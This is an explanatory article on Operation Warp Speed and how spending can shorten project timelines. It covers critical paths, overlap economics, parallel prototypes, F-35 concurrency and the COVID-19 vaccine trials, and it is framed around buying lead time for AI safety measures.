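# Operation Warp Speed and whether money can buy time for AI safety

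## What was Operation Warp Speed?

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government program, launched in May 2020, to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines far faster than any previous vaccine. The first Americans outside a clinical trial were vaccinated seven months later. The program bought speed by spending heavily and early. This raises the question of whether money could make up for lost time, as it seems to have done for vaccines, if warning of a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) comes too late for the response to be ready.

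An AI safety response is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from AI systems, such as a safeguard, a security upgrade, an inspection method or a software fix. Its lead time is the time between deciding on the measure and having it in use. If the lead time is two years and the warning comes six months before the danger, the response will be eighteen months late. Vaccine makers were in a worse position in early 2020, because a new vaccine usually took ten years or more and the virus was already spreading.

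### Launch, leaders and goal

President Donald Trump announced the program on 15 May 2020. It was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. The health side included the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which carry out and fund medical research; and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines and vaccines for emergencies, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. The military brought experience in moving supplies on a very large scale.

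Two people ran Operation Warp Speed. Moncef Slaoui, an immunologist who had led the vaccines division at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, took charge of the science. General Gustave Perna, who commanded the Army's supply organization, became chief operating officer.

Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the Second World War program that built the first atomic bomb. For *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues interviewed Robert Kadlec, the HHS official for emergency preparedness and one of the program's architects. He confirmed that Warp Speed's designers had used the Manhattan Project as their model. The wartime project paired a scientist, Robert Oppenheimer, with a general, Leslie Groves. It pursued three ways of enriching uranium at once and built large plants for all three before it had finished testing any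 of them. Warp Speed copied both the pairing and the at-risk spending, which means paying for a later stage before an earlier one has shown that the later one will be needed. Slaoui and Perna also had unusual freedom. According to D'Souza and colleagues, they could make most decisions without permission and could coordinate work across agencies.

HHS defined the goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. It set no date for the full 300 million, and people understood the goal differently. A launch-day Associated Press story, PBS NewsHour's *Trump expresses confidence in 'warp speed' vaccine push as studies ramp up* (2020), put the target at 300 million doses in stock by January. Slaoui spoke at the launch ceremony of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, according to the White House transcript. Perna's written testimony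 to the Senate nine months later, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021), described the objective as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough to vaccinate 300 million Americans by the middle of 2021. Vaccinating that many people with a two-dose vaccine takes 600 million doses.

Whether the program met its goal depends on how the goal is worded. It met the January date for first doses with about two weeks to spare, but fell far short of 300 million doses by January. Manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

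The program also covered treatments and diagnostic tests, but most of the money went to vaccines.

### How a vaccine normally comes into use

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how vaccines are usually developed. Researchers first choose a target, which is a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognize, and a candidate vaccine aimed at it. They then test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it looks safe and provokes a protective immune response.

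Trials in people follow, in three phases. In phase 1, usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers take the vaccine, and researchers study its safety and its side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to several hundred people and gives early evidence of the vaccine's effectiveness and common short-term side effects. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people, including some at higher risk of infection, and adds to the evidence on safety and effectiveness. If the results are good, the company applies for a license from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the trial data and the manufacturing process. Full-scale production and distribution come last.

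A company normally waits for the result of one stage before paying for the next. Two vaccine companies told GAO that this is partly for financial reasons, because every stage is expensive, especially the late ones, and each result helps show whether the next stage is likely to succeed. The odds justify this caution. D'Souza and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 7% of vaccine candidates with sponsors outside industry were licensed. Companies also usually wait for approval before starting mass production, although they have to do some manufacturing during the trials because the FDA needs a working process to review. Trump said at the launch that waiting to start mass production could by itself delay a vaccine by a year or more.

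So some of the ten years goes to work that can't be rushed, such as following volunteers to see who falls ill. The rest includes time that companies spend waiting by choice, to protect their money.

During a declared emergency, the FDA can also grant an emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. The company has to provide evidence that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This is a lower standard than licensing, and drugs that don't work can meet it. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gives the example of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA authorized against COVID-19. It withdrew the authorization when it found that they were ineffective.

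For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA went well beyond "may be effective" and asked for clear evidence of safety and effectiveness from phase 3 trials. According to Golob, Lugogo and colleagues (2021) in *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a vaccine had to show at least 50% efficacy, and the company needed at least two months of safety data, before the FDA would consider it. The FDA also expected each company to apply for a full license later.

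### The six vaccines

Officials started with more than 100 vaccine candidates from around the world, cut the list to 14 by the launch, and ended up supporting six. The six use three technologies to train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells.

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions, wrapped in a tiny particle of fat, that cause the body's cells to make the spike protein temporarily. A viral vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside a common cold virus that scientists have altered so that it cannot reproduce. A protein vaccine contains the spike protein and an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. Protein vaccines were the proven option, already in use against hepatitis B and tetanus. When the program began, no licensed vaccine in the United States used mRNA or a non-reproducing viral vector.

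| Developer | Technology | Doses per person | Phase 3 trial | Emergency use authorization by 1 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 2 | Began 27 July 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2 | Began 27 July 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | 1 | Began 22 September 2020 | End of February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | 2 | Began 31 August 2020 | None |
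| Novavax | Protein | 2 | Under way by January 2021 | None |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Protein | 2 | Not begun by January 2021 | None |

The two mRNA vaccines came first, and each showed an efficacy of about 95% in trials. The proven technology turned out to be the slowest of the three. Four of the six vaccines eventually got regulatory approval in the United States.

### From the genome to the first injection

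Most of the dates below come from HHS's record of its own actions. The source for the 5 June agreement is Packard's chronology in a Marine Corps University journal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | NIH scientists start work on a vaccine within hours of the virus's genome appearing online |
| 16 March | Moderna begins its phase 1 trial |
| 30 March | HHS announces $456 million for Janssen's candidate |
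| 16 April | HHS offers Moderna up to $483 million |
| 15 May | Trump announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 5 June | The health and defense secretaries sign an agreement on the partnership |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3 trials |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer vaccine |
| 14 December | First vaccinations in the United States outside trials |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |
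| 15 January 2021 | The incoming Biden administration announces that it will retire the program's name |
| Late February 2021 | The White House COVID-19 Response Team takes over the program's work |

The first US vaccination outside a trial came 338 days after the virus's genome was published, and Operation Warp Speed existed for the last 213 of those days. When Trump announced the program, Moderna had already been testing its vaccine in people for two months, and HHS had committed money to two of the six candidates. Warp Speed enlarged and organized an effort that was already under way, so it deserves only part of the credit for the eleven-month timeline.

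The usual comparison of ten years with ten or eleven months also overstates the time saved if part of the previous decade's research should be counted. Pfizer, Moderna and other companies could build on publicly funded work from that decade on coronaviruses, mRNA delivery and protein stabilization. D'Souza and colleagues argue that the program could not have kept to its schedule without it. Perna gave the Senate a closer comparison. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when researchers were also in a hurry and already had laboratory data, they took 12 months to get from phase 1 to phase 3. The same step took a little over four months for COVID-19.

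The end of the program was partly just a change of name. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Jen Psaki, the incoming press secretary, said the new administration had an "urgent need to address the failures of the Trump team approach to vaccine distribution". She added that many of the same civil servants would stay on within a different structure. Slaoui left, while Perna remained as chief operating officer. The two departments kept working together under a new name, the COVID-19 Countermeasures Acceleration Group. GAO found that the group dissolved at the end of December 2021 and HHS took over its duties.

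### What it cost

Published totals for the program range from $10 billion to more than $30 billion. Much of the difference comes from when each total was calculated and what it includes.

The lowest and earliest figure is the almost $10 billion that officials cited at the launch. Congress had directed this money to the effort, with more than $6.5 billion going through BARDA and $3 billion to NIH research. The administration then moved money from other health programs. In August 2020 it took $6 billion from the national emergency stockpile's allocation, and by September the budget had grown to as much as $18 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Redirects Testing, Mask Funds to Boost Vaccine War Chest* (2020).

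Many official accounts put the program's cost at $18 billion. *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), by Congress's research staff, lists contracts for the six vaccines totaling $18.2 billion. The largest were Pfizer's, at almost $6 billion, and Moderna's, at $5.9 billion including development. Needles, syringes and vials cost nearly $1 billion more. GAO's figure of about $13 billion is lower because it counts only what the two departments had legally committed by 31 December 2020, before some of the later orders.

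Officials who worked on the program give higher totals. Kadlec and Paul Mango, another official, put spending at $26–30 billion, and Perna told the Senate that his team had overseen more than $31 billion in contracts. D'Souza and colleagues report the disagreement without settling it. The most likely explanation for most of the disagreement is that Perna's operation also bought treatments, including millions of doses of antibody drugs, and paid for supplies and distribution.

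The program's boundary was also unclear. By the end of October 2020, BARDA had allocated $9.6 billion to COVID-19 vaccine work inside Warp Speed and another $5.7 billion to vaccine work outside it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). A total for government vaccine spending could reasonably include both. The $18 billion figure is better documented for the six vaccines alone, while the higher totals are closer to the cost of the whole operation.

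## How can money buy time?

Extra money speeds up a project only if it is spent on the steps that determine when the project ends. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers and economists worked out how to find those steps and how much it costs to speed them up. They mostly studied chemical plants and weapons, but their reasoning also applies to vaccines.

### The critical path

In most projects, some steps can't begin until others have finished. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. The table below describes a much simplified vaccine project, with invented durations.

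| Step | Months | Can't start until |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 5 | (can start at once) |
| Large trial | 8 | Early trials end |
| Regulator's review | 1 | Large trial ends |
| Converting a factory and making the first doses | 6 | Early trials end, because they settle the dose |
| Training vaccinators | 2 | (can start at once) |
| Distribution | 1 | Review, factory and training are all finished |

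The longest chain of steps, called the critical path, takes 15 months and runs through the early trials, the large trial, the review and distribution. The chain through the factory takes only 12 months, so the factory work could start three months late without delaying vaccinations. Planners call this slack "float". Steps on the critical path have no float, so if the large trial overruns by a month, the whole project finishes a month late.

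If the company waited for approval before paying for the factory, as vaccine makers usually do, the project would take 21 months instead of 15. The company can choose to avoid that delay, but distribution has to wait for the factory because until then there is nothing to distribute, and money can't change that. The two kinds of waiting differ in whether somebody could start the later step today if they were willing to lose what it costs. If they could, the wait is a way of saving money, and a funder who accepts the loss can remove it.

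The critical-path method comes from the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) explained how to draw a project as a network of arrows, one for each job, and calculate which jobs control the finishing date. They also counted waits for materials or authorization of funds as jobs, so the diagram shows funding delays alongside physical work.

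Kelley and Walker's first real test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they divided into 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The computer found a schedule two months shorter than the conventional estimate at no extra cost, although some of that gain may have come from padding in the estimate. Cutting another two months would have added just 1% to the direct costs that varied with the schedule. They thought a manager who couldn't see which jobs were critical would have quoted a far higher price for saving the four months and then hurried every job.

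DuPont didn't run that construction project on the new schedule, so those savings were only theoretical. It did use the method for maintenance at its Louisville plant, where the method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mostly through better planning.

Shortening one chain can make another chain critical. Suppose that recruiting more volunteers cuts the large trial in the example from eight months to four. The project gets only three months shorter, because the 12-month chain through the factory is now the longest. Spending more on the trial would save no time unless the factory also got faster.

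### Adding people and equipment

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) looks back on research into military weapons development that Scherer began with fellow economist Merton Peck. In a 1962 book, they described three ways to save time on a development project: assign more skilled people to it, overlap its steps, or try several approaches at once. They argued that an already efficient project can go faster only at a higher cost.

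Adding people is the most familiar method, but its returns diminish. Kelley and Walker gave each job a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible at any price. Space is one reason for the limit, since a manager may have ten workers for a job but room for only five. The right workers may also be unavailable. One of the DuPont schedules required 27 mechanics when the company had eight, and keeping to eight made the critical path about 20% longer.

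For software, the effect can even be negative. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed what is now called Brooks's law in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system from the people who are already behind schedule. The need for coordination also grows faster than the team. Ten programmers form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while twenty form 190. Brooks based the law on experience rather than measurement, and he admitted that it was an oversimplification. It also concerns people who join late. A team that is large from the start has longer to make up the time spent on training.

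Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was right about slow projects, which keep paying for offices, managers and idle staff. Speeding up such a project saves time and money until the waste is gone. After that, each month saved costs more than the last. In Scherer's analysis, speed is worth buying until the next month saved would cost more than a month's use of the finished product is worth.

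### When overlap pays

Overlap means running stages at the same time that would normally follow one another. Whether it's worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- C, the cost of the later stage
- p, the probability that the later stage will turn out to be needed
- T, the number of months that an early start takes off the whole project
- D, the harm done by each month of delay, in dollars

If the later stage does turn out to be needed, the developer would have had to pay C anyway. Starting early then adds nothing to the bill, and it avoids harm worth T × D. If the stage isn't needed, the developer has lost C and gained nothing. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives a break-even rule. Overlap pays when

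p × T × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the factory in the example costs $500 million, the vaccine has a one-in-four chance of success, and building early saves six months if the vaccine succeeds. The expected loss from building early is 0.75 × $500 million, or $375 million. If each month of delay does D dollars of harm, the expected benefit is 0.25 × 6 × D, or 1.5 × D. The two are equal when D is $250 million, so building early is worthwhile if a month of delay does more harm than that.

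The break-even harm falls to about $83 million a month if the chance of success is 50%, and rises to $750 million if it is 10%. An ordinary vaccine may not prevent even the lower amount, which is why companies wait. D'Souza and colleagues cite estimates that the pandemic caused billions of dollars of harm a day in the United States, so a factory could easily break even by preventing only a small part of it.

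T is the time saved on the whole project, which can be less than the length of the overlap. In the example, the developer saves the full six months whether it starts building the factory right after the early trials or up to three months later. If it waits all three months and the large trial goes badly in the meantime, it won't have spent the $500 million. But waiting that long leaves the factory no float, so any problem with construction delays the vaccine.

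### What the rule leaves out

The calculation assumes that the later stage is either useful as built or completely useless. Often the earlier stage shows that something needs changing, and the developer has to redo part of the later work. If the developer had to spend $200 million refitting the factory even after a success, and the refit took two of the six months saved, the break-even harm would rise from $250 million a month to $425 million.

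Overlap also means making decisions with less information. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a team working step by step can apply what it learns from one attempt, even a failed one, to the next. A team that has started everything at once has already made most of its choices. The value of the lost learning is hard to estimate, and the loss matters most when the basic science is still uncertain.

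Other omissions can favor overlap. For example, a factory that can switch to another product keeps some of its value if the first product fails. If the developer could recover half of the $500 million, the break-even harm would fall by half. But manufacturers typically make each vaccine in a plant designed for it, and changing products is cumbersome, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* (Cernuschi, Malvolti and colleagues, 2024).

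The harm from delay also changes over time. A vaccine is worth much less after a pandemic has ended than at its peak, so saving six months at the wrong time may be worth little. The harm also usually falls on people other than the developer. D'Souza and colleagues note that a company may get about the same price for its product whether it sells it now or in a year. The early factory may therefore be a bad investment if D is the company's lost income, but an excellent one if D is the harm to the whole public. This difference is the main argument for having a government pay for overlap.

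### Trying several candidates at once

Funders can also save time by backing a portfolio of candidates for the same goal, developed in parallel so that at least one is likely to succeed. The economist Richard Nelson analyzed this strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. His 1961 paper on parallel research and development uses the case of a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer retells.

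In the example, building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor. It will still work in the end, but finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100), or $90 million. The expected time, calculated the same way, is 58 months.

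A second prototype costs another $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. The table gives results for several plans. Scherer added the one-at-a-time plan, in which the Air Force builds another prototype only if the last one disappoints. The figures for three and four prototypes at once follow from Nelson's assumptions.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
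|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four prototypes at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

Nelson found that developing two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than developing only one. If a month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, the best choice is to develop three at once. Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel plans only with a single attempt. Testing designs one at a time is the cheapest plan, but also the slowest. Developing two prototypes at once costs $7.6 million more than that plan and saves about 15 months, so it is worth the money if a month of delay costs more than about $500,000.

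The result also depends on prototypes being cheap. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the Air Force had the best case for parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. If each prototype in the example cost $40 million instead of $10 million, a second one would add $28 million to the expected cost and save about seven months. The second prototype would then be worth building only if each month of delay cost almost $4 million or more.

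The atomic bomb project shows how poor early guesses can be. Scherer counts five approaches to making the bomb's nuclear material, including routes to both enriched uranium and plutonium. In December 1941, experts rated the centrifuge one of the two most promising. Less than a year later, they canceled its production plant because the technology proved intractable. The rankings of the five approaches changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a program that backed only the favorite could easily have chosen wrong.

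Running everything at once isn't always best, though. Scherer modeled a search in which each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success earns $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the attempts run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. Splitting the attempts between two years is considerably more profitable. The searcher can plan up to 174 attempts, because an early success makes the second batch unnecessary. This raises the chance of success to 83%, but the search takes 1.42 years on average instead of one. Spreading the work over three or four years adds little more profit. A larger yearly benefit makes it profitable to run more attempts at the same time.

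In Scherer's model, the attempts are independent. When candidates share a weakness, as two vaccines based on the same technology might, adding another helps less than the model implies.

### Weapons produced before testing ended

The military has used overlap for much longer than vaccine makers have. Under this practice, which it calls concurrency, production of a weapon begins before development has finished. Glass (1988) reviewed the results for the Congressional Budget Office in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*.

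Some concurrent programs went well. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile still met its most important goals without a significant delay or increase in cost. Defense officials also cite the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman missile as successes. The DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun, was a notable failure. The Army bought 146 of them before tests raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, and the program ended in 1985.

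Glass also compared 14 weapons from the 1970s by how much of their operational testing was scheduled after the decision to start production. In the four most concurrent programs, costs grew to an average of 288% of the original estimate, compared with 193% in the five least concurrent. The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was weak, at 0.38, and with so few programs it could easily be chance. The correlation between concurrency and delay was only 0.12.

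These figures are weak evidence on whether concurrency saves time, because Glass measured delay against each program's own plan, and concurrent programs start with shorter plans. A program that ran 50% over a three-year schedule would still finish sooner than one that met a six-year schedule. The most important comparison is between plans for the same program with and without concurrency, but Glass couldn't make it because the Defense Department didn't prepare alternative plans without concurrency.

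The main warning comes from the F-35, the most expensive weapons program in American history. The Pentagon began it in 2001, planning to overlap development, testing and production. By the end of 2012 the manufacturer had delivered 52 aircraft, but only about a third of the development flight tests were complete. The Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft, for $57.8 billion, before those tests ended, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013).

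When tests revealed a flaw, engineers had to fix both the design and the aircraft already built. In 2013 GAO estimated the cost of this rework at $1.7 billion over ten years of production. A later Pentagon estimate, which James Drew reported for Flightglobal, was almost the same and included $500 million for problems that officials expected but had not yet found.

The rework bill was about 3% of what the Pentagon planned to spend on those 289 aircraft, which would have been tolerable if the F-35 had arrived years earlier. Instead, between 2001 and 2012, the expected date for full-rate production slipped from 2012 to 2019, and the estimated cost per aircraft rose from $81 million to $161 million before adjusting for inflation. The original development program ended only in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). GAO names concurrency as a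 major cause of the delays and cost growth, along with decisions that officials made without knowing enough about the aircraft. Nobody has separated the effects of these two causes, which are closely connected because producing an aircraft before testing it means making decisions without that knowledge.

Frank Kendall, then in charge of buying the Pentagon's weapons, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. He said officials had trusted their design tools and simulations so much that they didn't expect tests to find serious problems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In terms of the break-even rule, they had overestimated the chance that the first aircraft would be usable as built and had not accounted for rework. Delay would also have done less harm than in a war or a pandemic, because the existing fighters could have stayed in service with upgrades.

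Tests of a fighter and tests of a vaccine also produce different kinds of results. Flight tests of a new aircraft typically produce a long list of changes, each of which may apply to every aircraft already built. A vaccine's formula normally stays fixed during its large trial, which shows whether the vaccine works well enough. The doses made in advance are worthless if it fails, but can be used without changes if it succeeds.

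## Which steps of vaccine testing were overlapped, and which were kept in order?

Vaccine companies overlapped much of the work that led up to phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine protects people. They could do far less to shorten phase 3, because it had to last until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19 and enough time had passed after the injections for side effects to appear. Moderna took 340 days to get from a finished vaccine design to authorization, and the last 144 came after phase 3 began.

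The two mRNA vaccines followed almost the same schedule. In both large trials, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, an injection of salt water.

| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials begin | 16 March 2020 (phase 1), May (phase 2) | 29 April (combined trial) |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| Volunteers in phase 3 | 30,420 | 43,548 |
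| COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group | 11 | 8 |
| COVID-19 cases in the placebo group | 185 | 162 |
| Efficacy | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Company applies for authorization | 30 November | 20 November |
| FDA's advisers meet | 17 December | 10 December |
| FDA authorizes the vaccine | 18 December | 11 December |

### From the genome to the first volunteer

None of the six Warp Speed vaccines required researchers to grow the virus itself, as many older vaccines do. GAO found that this shortened development and avoided the hazards of working with a dangerous virus. Work on an mRNA vaccine could start from the published genome alone. Moderna settled on its sequence on 13 January 2020 and injected its first volunteer 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* (Grigoryan and Pulendran, 2020). BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency vaccines, redirected an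 existing partnership with Moderna to COVID-19 in February, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022).

At least three of the six companies began phase 1 before they had finished some of the animal studies of safety and efficacy that normally come first. They ran the remaining studies alongside the human trials, and some were still going in January 2021, when the vaccines had reached late-stage trials. All six did test in animals whether their vaccine produced an immune response and helped the animals resist the virus.

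Companies also used results from earlier vaccines built on the same platform, or basic technology, but aimed at different targets. One company told GAO it had already done more than ten animal toxicity studies of its platform. None had raised a safety concern, so it decided it didn't need separate studies for its COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA confirmed in June 2020 that companies could rely on such knowledge where the law and the science allowed. This saved time without overlapping any steps, because the earlier studies were already complete. A company with an entirely new technology would have had no earlier results to use, whatever its budget.

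The first volunteers bore some of the risk of these shortcuts. Animal studies predict effects in people imperfectly, but they sometimes reveal a toxic effect, and that warning would have come too late for anyone already vaccinated. Few people faced this risk, because phase 1 trials are small.

### Shorter gaps between the phases

Pfizer wrote a single plan for phases 1, 2 and 3 and began the combined trial on 29 April, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. It therefore didn't have to set up a new trial for each phase. Researchers first compared two candidates in 195 adults. *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that BNT162b2 caused fewer reactions than the other candidate, especially in older people. Pfizer took BNT162b2 into the large trial.

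Moderna ran three separate trials but didn't wait for one to finish before starting the next. Its phase 2 trial began in May and gave 600 people either a placebo or a 50- or 100-microgram dose of vaccine, according to *Immune response to SARS-CoV-2 after a booster of mRNA-1273*. Phase 3 followed in July. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started phase 3, and GAO found that all five had done so before completing phase 1. An early trial continues for months after producing the results the next phase needs, because researchers keep checking on the volunteers.

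Companies also saved time by shortening the reviews between phases. One told GAO that it might normally take six months to study its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, and would meet the FDA to discuss the plan. For its COVID-19 vaccine, it reviewed the data and began moving to phase 3 in three weeks. It still reviewed trial data first, so much of the usual six months had probably gone to meetings, queues and competing projects.

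All six companies kept one step in its usual order by gathering early data on safety and antibodies from a small number of people before any large trial. In the government-supported trials, researchers also compared volunteers' antibodies with those of people who had recovered from COVID-19. These small trials were worth waiting for because they were quick and cheap compared with phase 3, and a bad result would have spared tens of thousands of people a useless or harmful injection.

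Because they moved quickly, the companies learned less about the best dose. One told GAO that the emergency left no time to find the smallest dose that worked. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of success, accepting that it might be more than they needed. Moderna committed to 100 micrograms for phase 3 only about two months after it began comparing that dose with 50 micrograms. The smaller dose would have let the same supply vaccinate twice as many people, but nobody knew in July whether it would protect them equally well.

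### Preparing the large trials in advance

A trial with 30,000 volunteers needs dozens of clinics with trained staff, laboratories and people willing to take part. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a part of NIH, began planning for this in April 2020, a few weeks after Moderna's first injection. This planning led to the COVID-19 Prevention Network, described in *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023). The network combined four existing research networks, three of which worked on HIV, and became part of Warp Speed in May.

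The network helped run five of the six large trials, all except Pfizer's. Its clinics worked alongside others that the companies hired, and each trial enrolled volunteers at between 86 and 130 sites. If one vaccine had failed early, the clinics could have tested another, so preparing them was less risky than building a factory for a single product.

Companies, scientists and officials also agreed on common rules for the five trials, including matching definitions of mild, moderate, severe and critical disease and similar statistical methods. While the trials were running, one 11-member safety board monitored all five and could see which volunteers had received the vaccine. Regulators from the United States and Europe often joined the discussions. FDA staff reviewed each trial's size and main measure of success, so a company could be fairly sure that a good result would count. As Johnson and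 colleagues point out, the common rules also allowed general comparisons between the vaccines.

It is hard to say how much time the network saved. Mena Lora and colleagues, who were part of the network, credit it with getting the trials under way quickly. But Pfizer, which had long experience of large trials, ran its own at 152 sites. Pfizer started on the same day as Moderna and applied for authorization ten days earlier, so the network can't explain the speed of the first vaccine. The network was probably more useful to smaller companies.

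The network also slowed enrollment at times to raise the share of participants from minority groups, whom the pandemic had hit harder. White volunteers were signing up faster, so some sites stopped enrolling them for a while. In four of the trials, 47% of participants at the network's US sites belonged to racial or ethnic minorities.

### Waiting for volunteers to fall ill

Volunteers in a phase 3 trial return to their normal lives after injection, and researchers count how many fall ill in the vaccine group and in the placebo group. If the groups are the same size, efficacy is one minus the number of vaccine cases divided by the number of placebo cases. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

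The five trials that the network supported each needed about 150 cases. If a vaccine halves the risk of illness, about 100 of the 150 people who fall ill should be in the placebo group and 50 in the vaccine group. A standard calculation then gives a plausible range for the efficacy of about 30% to 64%. The planners had designed the trials to show almost exactly this, an efficacy of 50–60% with a lower limit of 30%. With only 15 cases, split 10 to 5, the range would run from below zero to 83%, so the vaccine might still be useless.

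The planners expected a trial to take about six months from the start of enrollment to reach 150 cases. Money could shorten the wait by paying for a larger trial, and Pfizer enlarged its trial from 30,000 people to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. But the wait depended even more on how common the virus was. People in Moderna's placebo group fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 a year. At that rate, a group of 14,000 would have 185 cases in less than three months. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same group would have needed more than two years.

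The autumn wave of infections sped up the trials. Moderna's trial had recorded 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, according to the FDA (2020) briefing on the vaccine, so it recorded more cases in those two weeks than in all the time before. Part of the increase came from the growing epidemic, and the rest came from volunteers who had just passed two weeks after their second dose, when their cases began to count.

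Researchers could also recognize success early because the vaccine was very effective, so few vaccinated people became cases. Of the first 95 cases in Moderna's trial, 90 were in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, which put the efficacy at 94.5% and almost certainly above 86%.

If researchers had known what level of antibodies protects people from COVID-19, they could have avoided the wait by measuring antibodies in a much smaller group a few weeks after vaccination. Researchers already had such a measure for influenza. Johnson and colleagues give it part of the credit for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, which reached the public less than six months after scientists had the virus's sequence. But when Grigoryan and Pulendran reviewed the COVID-19 evidence in 2020, nobody knew what level was enough or how long it would last. Researchers needed the phase 3 trials to find out.

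### Waiting for side effects

The FDA required a median of two months of safety follow-up after the final dose, so at least half the volunteers had to reach that point. Most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. Enrolling more people makes rare side effects easier to find, but it doesn't shorten the two-month follow-up.

If Moderna had injected all 30,000 volunteers on 27 July, they would have had their second dose on 24 August and completed two months of follow-up on 24 October. The trial actually passed a median of two months of follow-up between 7 and 21 November. Even with unlimited money for enrollment, Moderna could have saved only about a month.

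The two waits ran at the same time, and the wait for safety data lasted longer. When Moderna had its 90 to 5 result on 7 November, its median follow-up was seven weeks, and by then the schedule depended on the safety follow-up.

Safety questions could also halt a trial. AstraZeneca's US trial went on hold after a volunteer in another trial of the same vaccine developed transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. Janssen's trial paused once over an unexplained illness and again over a rare clotting disorder.

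### Would infecting volunteers have been faster?

More people died because of the wait. The official US death count rose by about 2,700 a day between 11 December 2020 and 5 February 2021. Some scientists and ethicists had proposed testing vaccines faster through human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus.

Researchers had already done challenge studies with milder coronaviruses. In one that Grigoryan and Pulendran describe, 10 of 15 volunteers became infected with a virus that causes colds. At that rate, in a trial with 50 people per group, about 33 people would be infected in the unvaccinated group and about two in the group given a 95% effective vaccine. A trial of 100 volunteers could therefore show within weeks whether a vaccine worked, which took several months in trials with tens of thousands of people.

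Supporters argued that young, healthy adults rarely died of COVID-19 and that society lets people take comparable risks for others, such as donating a kidney. Opponents pointed out that doctors had no treatment that could reliably save a seriously ill volunteer, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. A single death might also have turned the public against the vaccines. Only the lives saved by an earlier vaccine could justify the risk to volunteers, so the strength of the ethical objection depends on how much time the trial would have saved.

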